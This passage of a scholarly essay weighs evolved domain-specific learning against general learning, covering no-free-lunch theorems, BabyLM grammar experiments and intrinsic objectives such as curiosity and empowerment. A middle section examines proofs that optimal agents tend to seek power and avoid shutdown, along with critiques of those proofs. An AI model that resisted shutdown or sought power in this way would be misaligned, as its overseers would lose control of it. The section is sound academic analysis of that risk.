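The Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards and other signals that guide learning. In a deliberately simplified example, Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and a human's rewards gaining status, so similar learning procedures produce very different animals. The Steering Subsystem can also trigger actions without any learning. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, because a mouse that had to learn about hawks by trial and error might die the first time it met one.

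Byrnes uses this case to explain why brains process vision twice, once in the cortex and once in an evolutionarily old part of the brainstem. Some cells in a mouse's cortex may come to represent birds, but experience determines which ones, so genes cannot connect those cells to an escape response in advance. The response therefore needs a cruder detector whose location genes can specify. This supports Tooby and colleagues' view that an evolved fear requires at least a rough evolved way of detecting its object.

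Byrnes's model supports Samuels, Buller, and Chiappe and MacDonald on the number of learning mechanisms, since a few general procedures do most of the learning about food, danger and other people. But it supports Cosmides and Tooby on the criterion of success, since Byrnes holds that all motivation comes ultimately from the Steering Subsystem, which contains many specific drives that differ between species. In his model, general learning and evolved modularity largely describe different parts of the brain, whereas *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a forum essay, presents them as rival accounts of it.

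A related proposal puts more of the specialization into learning. Adam Marblestone, who wrote admiringly about Byrnes's work in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, suggested in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error), and that these might train different parts of the cortex. The evidence for several kinds of dopamine signal fits this suggestion at least as well as it fits a single reward.

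Byrnes presents his division as a hypothesis. The 90% figure measures volume, and a small region can hold many separate circuits, so the list of innate drives could be long even if the figure is right.

Social approval is a difficult case for the model. The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity, so it needs some simpler cue that another person approves. A smile or a warm voice might be enough for an infant. But adults also care what absent strangers think of them, and a smile detector alone cannot explain that.

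## No-free-lunch theorems and how much a learner must assume

A learner with a full set of evolved rewards still has to find the actions that earn them. The last of the three reasons Cosmides and Tooby gave in 1994 concerns this difficulty. It is combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of alternatives with each successive choice. If an animal can choose among 100 actions each minute, as Tooby and Cosmides assume, there are a trillion possible sequences after six minutes and 10¹²⁰ after an hour, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences would achieve nothing or kill the animal. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a purely general mind would have to evaluate every alternative it could define.

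The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only for a learner that treats each sequence as a separate item. A temporal-difference learner instead stores a value for each action in each situation. If an animal can tell 1,000 situations apart and has 100 possible actions in each, it has 100,000 values to learn, however long the sequences become. What it learns at the riverbank is useful whichever path brought it there. This works only if situations recur and if what happens next depends mainly on the present situation rather than on how the animal got there. Both are assumptions about the world, but neither is specific to food or mates.

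The saving is large but still not enough, because an animal that can detect 30 yes-or-no features of its surroundings could face more than a billion different situations, most of which it will never meet. It has to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and something has to determine which similarities matter.

### Frames

Tooby and Cosmides discuss combinatorial explosion together with what they call the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a difficulty in logic. A robot that has painted a block needs to conclude that the block is still where it was, and programmers did not want to write a separate rule for everything that painting leaves unchanged. Tooby and Cosmides use the term much more broadly, for the failure of any system that starts with too little structure to solve real problems. They count Chomsky's argument about grammar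 as one case, since infinitely many grammars could have produced any finite sample of sentences. Vision is another, because infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could produce the same image.

A frame, in their sense, supplies what the data leave open. It divides the world into kinds of things, suggests possible actions, sets a goal and gives criteria for success and failure. In one frame, for example, people are solid objects that cannot pass through walls. In another, used in football and war, they are members of two sides with opposed aims. A frame therefore combines factual assumptions with standards of success, although a learner might need many of one and few of the other.

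Tooby and Cosmides also argue that generality is itself a disadvantage. The wider the range of problems a mechanism has to handle, the fewer shared features it can rely on. A frog can catch insects with a simple detector because insects share features that objects in general lack. A perfectly general system could rely only on what is true "of every situation in any conceivable universe", which would leave it almost helpless. Computer scientists have proved something close to this last claim.

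### Eight ways to complete a table

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out that a learner without bias cannot generalize. If it gives equal weight to every rule that fits its data, half of those rules give "yes" for any new case and half give "no", so the learner can repeat what it has seen but has no basis for judging anything else.

Suppose an animal sorts berries by three features: red or green, soft or firm, and shiny or dull. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of berry, each of which is either sweet or not. The animal has tasted five kinds. The three soft ones were sweet and the two firm ones were not. It has not yet tasted green soft dull berries, red firm dull ones or green firm shiny ones. Each of these three kinds could be sweet or not, so there are eight possible outcomes, all consistent with what the animal has tasted.

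The table compares two rules for predicting which of the untasted kinds of berry are sweet. The softness rule predicts that soft berries are sweet and firm ones are not, while the contrary rule predicts the opposite for every untasted kind.

| Green soft dull | Red firm dull | Green firm shiny | Softness rule: correct out of 3 | Contrary rule: correct out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | sweet | sweet | 1 | 2 |
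| sweet | sweet | not | 2 | 1 |
| sweet | not | sweet | 2 | 1 |
| sweet | not | not | 3 | 0 |
| not | sweet | sweet | 0 | 3 |
| not | sweet | not | 1 | 2 |
| not | not | sweet | 1 | 2 |
| not | not | not | 2 | 1 |

Each rule gets half of its 24 predictions right. Any other rule would do the same, because its prediction for any given berry is right in four rows and wrong in the other four. Tasting more kinds does not help either. After the animal has tasted seven kinds, two rows remain, and its guess about the last berry is right in only one of them.

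Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version of this result. Loosely stated, for any two learning methods, each does better than the other on the same number of possible targets, when performance is measured only on cases outside the training data. This applies even to cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several methods on data held back from training and picks the one with the fewest errors. Picking the method with the most errors would do better on just as many targets as picking the one with the fewest. Researchers call this and similar results the no-free-lunch theorems.

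### What the equal weighting assumes

The averages in the table count all eight rows equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. We would get equal weights if someone tossed a coin to decide whether each kind of berry was sweet. We can't predict later tosses from earlier ones, so all methods do equally well in such a world.

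The tie disappears when the weights change. Suppose that the row in which softness alone decides has a probability of one half, and the other seven rows share the rest equally. A rule's expected accuracy is then

expected accuracy = Σ P(f) × (accuracy on f)

where f stands for a row, P(f) is its probability, and the sum runs over all eight rows. The softness rule now gets 71% of its predictions right and the contrary rule gets 29%. If the favoured row were the one in which the contrary rule is always right, the two figures would swap. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, presents a more general formula of this kind as the heart of the matter. A method performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets.

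Wolpert denies that the theorems recommend equal weights. He takes them to show that anyone who prefers one method to another must assume something about which problems are likely. Pointing out that the real world is not random is not enough to justify a preference, because an unequal weighting could favour the contrary rule as easily as the softness rule. Averaged over all possible weightings, the methods tie again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average gives every weighting equal weight, so it needs as much defence as the first. They see no reason why only Wolpert's critics should bear the burden of proof.

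They keep a weaker result that does not depend on weights. Any method that goes straight from data to predictions does badly in some situation where another method does well. This establishes Mitchell's point that every learner needs an inductive bias, and so supports Tooby and Cosmides's claim that a system with no frame at all could not learn. It does not show how much the bias has to contain, or whether it has to concern anything as specific as snakes or siblings.

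### A preference for simple explanations

A preference for simplicity is one candidate for a very general bias. Computer scientists measure the simplicity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print it. A learner with a simplicity prior gives more initial weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, for instance by halving the weight for each extra bit of program length.

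Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use this measure to explain why the theorems matter so little in practice. Almost all possible data are complex. Of all binary strings of a given length, at most 1 in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise. Real datasets are much less random. When they used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, many sets of labels shrank far too much to be random.

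Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, number sequences produced by short formulas, such as n(n + 2), which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on when n starts at 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula became more complex. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random settings. These too produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than chance would.

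In their experiment most relevant to the dispute about domains, Goldblum and colleagues used convolutional networks, which engineers designed for images. These networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. The researchers took tables of data on matters such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained the networks on the resulting pictures. The assumptions about neighbouring pixels made no sense for these data, yet the networks predicted new cases well. The researchers also calculated a limit on how many errors a learner biased towards simple solutions should make, and this limit came close to explaining the networks' accuracy by itself.

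In reply to earlier work of this kind, Wolpert argues that a simplicity prior is one more assumption, so its success is "completely consistent" with the theorems. He is right, but this is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' claim that a single assumption suits a great many real problems. The evidence for that claim is probably somewhat biased in its favor, since people tend to collect and publish datasets that contain patterns.

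How simple a rule is also depends on the learner's vocabulary. "Soft berries are sweet" is a short rule for an animal that can feel softness. Another animal might detect only a berry's colour and whether the berry belongs to a mixed group, made up of the soft red berries and the firm green ones. For this animal, the soft berries are the red ones inside the group and the green ones outside it, so it needs a longer rule to express the same fact. With enough data the choice of vocabulary stops mattering, but five tasted berries are too few for this. Cosmides and Tooby could therefore say that evolution contributes specific knowledge by making certain features easy to notice. An animal with a general simplicity bias would have this knowledge in its senses and detectors, and would need no separate rules for learning about berries.

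### One bias or many

The theorems show that every domain requires some bias. It doesn't follow that each domain requires a different bias, just as it doesn't follow that each child in a family has a different mother because every child has one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a related mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in Hume. Hume thought that all reasoning from experience depends on a single principle, that nature is uniform. Sober objected that every such inference may need some assumption without all of them needing the same one.

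Sober's objection gives Cosmides and Tooby some support, because it allows different inferences to depend on different local assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think machine learning usually works this way. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user is willing to consider. In Bayesian learning, for example, the user specifies how probable each hypothesis is before seeing the data, and a general formula updates those probabilities. The same formula works for berries or for kinship, but it needs different initial probabilities for each. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that one can justify such a method relative to a model, but cannot justify the model absolutely.

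Natural selection could give an animal its local assumptions, much as an engineer usually chooses the model for a machine, but the animal could also get them from earlier learning. A person who has learned that berries on one bush are usually alike can start by assuming the same of the next bush. The need for local assumptions is therefore evidence for innate knowledge only where earlier learning could not have supplied them.

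Goldblum and colleagues argue that even the engineer's choice can often be automated. Suppose a program tries 100 million different models on a classification problem and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 examples held back from training. They calculate that its accuracy on new examples will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its score, so luck could have raised that score only slightly. The margin is this small because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so squaring the number of models would not quite double the number of examples needed.

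This is a partial answer to combinatorial explosion. A huge number of hypotheses does not by itself require a huge amount of data, because a learner can check every hypothesis against the same examples. But an animal that tries one sequence of actions usually learns little about the others. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train 100 million models. Even if a learner has enough data to recognize a good answer, it still needs an efficient way to search for one.

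In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides mocked the recurring hope that some new technology would rescue general-purpose learning. Their latest example was connectionism, the study of neural networks, which they said was also showing the need for content-specific structure, "a logical inevitability". Machine learning has since gone largely the other way. Goldblum and colleagues point out that engineers used to write separate systems for images, text and other kinds of data, with hand-designed features for each, but now use one type of neural network, the transformer, for most of these tasks. A trained transformer contains a lot of specific knowledge, but it learns that knowledge from data.

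Tooby and Cosmides have a better argument that doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorems. They point out that a mind with both general and specialized mechanisms can do everything that a purely general one can, and more. Specialized knowledge is most valuable when data are scarce or mistakes are dangerous, and both are true for an animal learning about predators. Built-in knowledge is therefore likely in such cases because it is more efficient.

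### Grammar as a test

Tooby and Cosmides wrote in 1992 that many problems people routinely solve are not solvable by "any known general problem-solving strategy". They gave one example, how children acquire language, and cited formal studies of it. Their claim covers only known strategies, so someone might later find a general one that works.

English questions show why the problem looked so hard. To turn "The man will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A child could conclude from such examples that the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb, or that it is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences, such as "The man who did read the book will leave." The second rule correctly gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?", while the first gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Sentences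 that would show the child which rule is right make up less than 0.1% of speech to children by one estimate, yet children follow the correct rule by the age of four or five. The child is in the same position as the animal with its untasted berries, and nativists conclude that children are born with some knowledge of grammar that excludes the wrong rule.

Large language models learn to predict the next word in a text. Nobody gives them rules of grammar, yet they produce fluent English and form questions correctly. The transformer has its own biases, but engineers also use it for images and other data, so it reasonably counts as a general method. If the 1992 claim is about what general methods can learn, it is no longer true.

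A nativist can reply that children have much less to learn from than language models do. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. The model's total is more than 100,000 times larger. With that much text, a model might encounter the rare decisive sentences many thousands of times.

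### Models with a child's share of words

Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has tested how much language models can learn from less data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another, and adds a track that covers Dutch and Chinese as well as English. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a practical aim, to make training cheaper, and a scientific one, to find out which features of a child's situation make efficient learning possible.

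Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, ran the most direct test. They trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words, a range that covers most estimates of what a child has heard by the age of five. About three quarters of the words in the three smaller sets came from transcribed speech, including conversations with children, and the rest came from simple written texts. They then tested four parts of grammar that linguists often cite as evidence for innate knowledge:

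- how to form questions, as in the example above;
- which noun a word such as "herself" can refer to;
- where a question word cannot come from, which rules out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?";
- when "want to" can shorten to "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but wrong in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

For each, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a similar incorrect one. Neural networks did better than chance after training on only 10 million words. The decisive examples were very rare in their training data, as they are in speech to children, so the models must have relied partly on indirect evidence from other constructions. Yang and colleagues regard this as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only route to such knowledge.

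But as the amount of text increased, the models improved more slowly than children on most of the four, although the tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Scoring better than chance is also a low standard. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study, with stricter tests, in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the restrictions on question words that children show signs of knowing at about age three.

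If children learn faster because they have innate knowledge of grammar, adding such knowledge to a model should help. Yang and colleagues tried three extra biases, two specific to language and one general. All three improved the models' overall performance on grammar, but none consistently helped with the four difficult cases. The lack of a linguistic bias therefore does not by itself explain the remaining gap. Children may still have innate knowledge of grammar, since the researchers may have added the wrong kind.

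*Baby Scale* (2026) reports a test with even more natural data, transcripts of videos recorded by individual children between six months and three years old. As the amount of data grew, models trained on these transcripts improved at a reasonable rate on grammar, but they improved more slowly on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. The older debate might lead one to expect the reverse, because it treated grammar as the part that general learning could not acquire. Meaning may be harder for these models partly because they get only words, while a child can also see what people are talking about. Results also varied substantially from one child's transcripts to another's.

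### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky and others have a different objection, that language models are too general for us to learn anything about people from them. All known human languages have rules that depend on how words group into phrases, but none has a rule that depends on counting words, such as one that puts a negative exactly three words after the verb. Chomsky holds that people could not acquire such a language in the normal way, and that language models learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones.

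In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a small model by current standards. They trained it on ordinary English and on versions they had altered by shuffling words, reversing them or adding rules based on counting. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently. Many researchers took this as a sign that general networks already have something like human preferences.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. They altered each language in six ways. One version swapped the first and third words of every sentence, and another put a marker three words after each verb instead of directly after it. They measured learning by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next word. GPT-2 usually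 learned the altered language as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Perplexity also varied much more from one language to another than between a language and its altered versions. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise found that a model's learning did not separate real languages from impossible ones in comparisons across languages.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) gives the nativist interpretation. On this account, the altered languages that gave models trouble were more complex or close to random, so they had little structure to learn, and the important fact is that models easily learned some languages that people supposedly cannot. This explanation fits Goldblum and colleagues' findings, since a learner that prefers simple patterns should struggle with a shuffled language but easily learn a rule about counting to three.

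Other researchers are more hopeful. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes gradually changing the design of models until they better distinguish possible from impossible languages, and then asking which changes made the difference. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) reports that models come to share some human preferences about word order, and treats this as relevant because the models have no innate bias specific to language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) agrees that models do not reliably distinguish the two, but points out that linguists still have no solid theory of which grammars humans cannot learn.

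The nativist interpretation may well be right about people. If children would reject a counting rule that GPT-2 accepts, they have a bias that GPT-2 lacks, and this bias might help to explain why they need fewer words to learn a language. But it does not make the 1992 claim true. A model that learns impossible languages as easily as English is a very general learner, and it has learned English. The evidence therefore suggests that grammar can be learned without a bias specific to grammar, though such a bias could make learning faster.

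### What the theorems take as given

Tooby and Cosmides thought that the problems beyond any known general strategy included, at a minimum, "all motivational problems". We can learn little about these from a language model's success with grammar. When a model predicts the next word in a training text, the text supplies the correct answer, and the designers decided in advance that a correct prediction counts as success. A person who decides how much food to give a cousin gets no similar answer afterward. A language model can learn what people write about generosity, but that is still knowledge about text.

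The no-free-lunch theorems have the same limit, because they concern a learner that already has a loss function, a rule that scores how bad each possible mistake is. They give no reason to choose one loss function over another. The theorem behind the berry table uses the simplest one, in which every wrong prediction counts as one point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the results may fail for other loss functions. In Wolpert's version for search problems, the researcher supplies a measure of performance, and the theorem holds for any measure.

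How a learner weighs its errors can matter as much as the facts do. Suppose an animal has learned that an unfamiliar berry is 80% likely to be nourishing and 20% likely to be poisonous. If eating a bad berry and refusing a good one each lose the animal one point, eating has an expected loss of 0.2 points and refusing has an expected loss of 0.8, so the animal should eat. If poisoning loses it ten points, the expected loss from eating rises to 2 and the animal should refuse. A simplicity prior may help the animal reach the 80% estimate after fewer tastings, but it cannot determine how bad poisoning is compared with hunger.

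A learner could have a prior over objectives as well as facts. It might average over many possible rewards, or infer other people's goals from their behavior. It would still need some reason to act on that average or to care about those goals.

In one of Wolpert's examples, a program searching for the lowest point of a landscape can move downhill at every step, and one searching for the highest point can move uphill. Knowing that the landscape is smooth helps both programs equally, but it doesn't determine whether low or high ground counts as success. That is part of the performance measure, which the program must have before it starts searching.

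## Prediction, curiosity, control and survival as general objectives

A measure of performance can be general, with no reference to food, mates or any other specific domain. Researchers have tried several such measures as the objective of a learning program or a model animal: avoiding surprises, seeking surprises, staying in control and keeping the body stable. If one of them produced competent behaviour across domains, it would be a counterexample to the premise that no observable cue tracks fitness well enough to guide a general learner.

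### One model, opposite goals

Two animals with the same map of the berry bushes can have opposite goals, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning makes this point exact. Computer scientists describe a reinforcement learning problem by its states, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a version without rewards, which is a complete model of how the world works. From it one can calculate f(s), the expected number of times a policy will visit state s, with later visits counting for less. Adding rewards gives the policy's value:

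V = Σ f(s) × R(s)

where R(s) is the reward in state s and the sum runs over all states. If we reverse the sign of every reward, every f(s) stays the same and every V changes sign, so the best policy becomes the worst. A learner that knew everything in the model would still have no evidence for R over −R.

The learner might instead consider all possible goals at once. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives three conditions for an agent's goals to be random. Any assignment of values to outcomes must be as likely as every rearrangement of the same values, no assignment can be ruled out in advance, and the agent must not value all outcomes equally. The first condition makes each outcome as likely as any other to be the best, so averaging over goals favours none of them. Learning methods tie in much the same way under the no-free-lunch theorems.

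### What survives averaging

Averaging over reward functions does favour some moves, however. Suppose a traveller can turn left to reach a single end state, or right to reach a junction with a choice of three others, and is rewarded only for the end state reached. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so turning right is optimal for three quarters of reward functions, ignoring ties.

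Travellers with opposite goals can make the same move. In half of all cases, the end state on the left ranks second or third among the four, so the best and the worst are both on the right. A traveller with those rewards will turn right, and so will one with exactly the opposite rewards, though they will take different paths at the junction.

Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this result. They define one move as offering at least as many options as a second if, after relabelling some states, every pattern of visits that can follow the second move can also follow the first. In that case, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favour the first move as favour the second.

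The proof applies only to agents that choose optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. The two sets of options must match exactly, and they must lead to parts of the world that the agent cannot reach in other ways. These conditions are easier to meet for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, because only the places where it could settle have to match. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible end states. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for such an agent to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

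An action that leaves more options open can still be the worse choice for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that goes north can still reach three end states, while one that goes northeast can reach only two of them. Going north gives the agent more power, which they measure by the average reward it could obtain (3/4 against 2/3). But north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a longer route to the two end states that can be reached either way.

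In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally. They showed that a similar tendency appears whenever changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. An agent that makes the same choice under every setting is an exception.

A more basic difficulty is that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the place on the left is a cave, and we treat ten corners of it as separate end states with their own random rewards, turning left becomes optimal for 10 out of 13 reward functions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses this against Turner and colleagues' suggestion that optimal agents would generally stop people from shutting them down. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a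 large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would now go to Dreamland. If an intelligent agent would treat all these states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an actual agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is implausible that he could easily have valued them the other way round. The objection is even stronger for animals, since natural selection has favoured some preferences over others for a very long time.

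Tarsney is more sympathetic. If one situation allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. With some idealization, this covers staying alive, since a living agent can always do nothing, and acquiring free information, since an agent can always ignore it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. A family that moves to the coast can fish but may no longer be able to farm, and whether it has gained power depends on what it wants to eat. Tarsney concludes that we can often predict nothing from this result without knowing the agent's goals, though we can predict more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

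All these results concern agents that already want something. An agent that valued every outcome equally would have no reason to turn right rather than left, and Tarsney excludes such agents because they have no final goals. Keeping one's options open is therefore a derived value, which very different final values can produce. Cosmides and Tooby's animal could learn to value its own survival in this way, but only if it already wanted something it had to be alive to get.

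A designer can still take something that is useful for many goals, such as information, control or survival, and make it the learner's final goal.

### Avoiding surprise

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, treats both perception and action as ways of avoiding surprise. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the animal's model gives to it. The animal usually can't calculate this directly, so it reduces a quantity called free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula as

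F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here q(s) is what the animal believes about the hidden causes s of its observations. The KL term measures how far that belief is from the one its model and observations support, and is zero when the two agree. The animal can lower F by improving its beliefs or by acting so that it observes what it expected.

In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston and his colleagues used this principle to solve a standard test problem without reward. A simulated car has to reach a point on a hillside that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The researchers first put the car in an altered environment that carried it to the target, where it learned to expect to be. Back in the ordinary environment, it drove to the target because it expected to end up there. The researchers therefore set the car's goal by choosing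 what it would learn to expect.

The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. Nothing unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so an animal that wanted only to avoid surprise should go in and stay until it starved. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated this objection, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives the usual reply, that surprise is relative to a model. Sitting in the dark has a surprise of 4.6 for a person whose model gives it a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for an animal whose model gives it 99%. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point with the example of a bat, which might well expect to spend long periods in a dark room.

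The reply works, but only by giving the animal a criterion of success and calling it an expectation. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the expectations that define surprise can be innate, and natural selection may have supplied some of them, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. An animal that learned all its expectations from experience would, after a week without food, expect to be hungry and not be surprised by it. To keep looking for food, the animal has to go on expecting to be well fed despite the evidence, so this expectation functions as a preference.

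Later versions of the theory make this explicit by scoring actions on expected free energy, which rewards the animal for gathering information and for reaching the sensations it prefers. The comparison in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that without the preferences, minimizing free energy amounts to having accurate beliefs. The designer then has little to supply, but the objective tracks fitness no better than accurate beliefs do. Adding the preferences makes it track fitness only as well as they do. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* dismisses the dark-room problem because a model may or may not count dark rooms among an agent's characteristic states. But if the principle fits either kind of model, it can't be what makes one of them better for the animal.

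A language model in ordinary training avoids the dark-room problem because other people choose the text it has to predict. But a model rewarded for its own confidence is exposed to the problem, since it can become confident by giving predictable answers.

### Looking for surprise

A curious agent uses the same quantity with the opposite sign. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded programs for failing to predict the results of their own actions:

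r = −ln p(φ(next screen) | current screen, action)

where φ is a compressed description of the screen. As the program learns to predict a place, the place stops being rewarding and the program moves on. The dark room bores it. These two objectives are a real case of one predictive model serving a reward and its opposite.

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The programs never received the score during training. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal part of the goal. In Breakout, for example, a program rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

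Curious programs still beat random play in 75% of the Atari games when φ was learned, and in 70% when φ was a fixed random network. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear. A program that seeks surprises therefore also scores points. It learns to stay alive as well, because death returns it to a starting position that it already predicts well. Another program discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. and defeated bosses. When curious players controlled both sides of a game of Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the software that ran the game.

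These are impressive results for an objective that isn't specific to any game. But random play is a low standard, and in a quarter of the Atari games the curious program did no better. In some, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it did worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as often as it does because people design games to lead players to new things and reward them for getting there. Natural environments aren't designed this way, so curiosity alone would draw an animal to an unfamiliar tiger or poisonous mushroom as readily as to an unfamiliar edible fruit.

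Curiosity also fails when an outcome is truly random, because even a perfect model cannot predict it, and the agent's average reward stays equal to the outcome's entropy, or unpredictability. A television that jumps to one of 30 channels at random gives a reward of ln 30, or about 3.4, every time the agent presses the button, while a maze the agent has fully learned gives none.

Burda and colleagues built such a television into a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the farthest one. Without curiosity, a program never found the reward and so had nothing to learn from. With curiosity, it usually learned to reach the reward every time. When the maze also contained the television, learning slowed drastically, although some programs still succeeded after long training. Curiosity helped the programs reach a goal that the researchers had chosen.

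Researchers have since tried to reward learning instead of prediction error. In 2019 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained several predictive models at once and rewarded an agent for finding things the models disagreed about. When the agent watches a television showing random pictures, all the models eventually predict the same average picture, so the disagreement and the reward fade. This addresses the television problem but not the mushroom problem, because the agent can still be rewarded for learning facts that aren't worth learning.

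Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that adaptation needs both the pursuit of objectives and an open-ended search for novelty. Some programs that search this way keep any new design that meets a minimal criterion, such as staying viable, without ranking the survivors. This is closer to natural selection than curiosity alone is. But the designer has to set the criterion and usually decides which differences between designs count as new.

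### Staying in control

An agent that seeks control has a different way to resist the random television. Klyubin and colleagues named an agent's ability to control its environment its "empowerment" in 2005. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the usual definition:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is a series of actions that begins in state s, and S′ is the state that results. I is their mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about the actions by observing the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. When each series of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states that the agent can reach and tell apart. An agent that can stay put or step in any of four directions has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of one-step empowerment in the middle of a room, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits in a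 corner, and none if it is dead.

According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), part of the original motivation for empowerment was to unify drives as different as accumulating money, leading a gang, staying healthy and keeping blood sugar steady. A single cue that covered all of these would be very close to what Cosmides and Tooby thought impossible.

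In some settings, empowerment produces sensible behaviour without a stated task. Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone showed in 2011 that a controller seeking empowerment will swing up a simulated pendulum and balance it upright, a position from which small pushes can send it in many directions. Turner and colleagues cite studies in which programs interacting with people were helpful when they maximized the person's empowerment and hostile when they minimized it.

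Empowerment counts only the variety that an agent can produce on purpose, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) emphasizes. A button that changes the channel at random therefore adds little, because the agent can only choose whether to press it, and a choice between two actions conveys at most one bit. A working remote control with 30 buttons provides log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, and this value does not fall as the agent becomes familiar with it. An agent that looks one step ahead would therefore prefer holding the remote control to standing in the middle of the room.

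The formula isn't specific to any domain, but it leaves the designer several decisions. One is how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a state's empowerment alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. They also show that two states can have the same empowerment even though one gives the agent more control over what happens along the way. Another decision is what the agent can sense, because influence it can't observe doesn't count. Exact values also take a lot of computation, so *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) uses an approximation. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring empowerment per joule to account for the energy that control uses.

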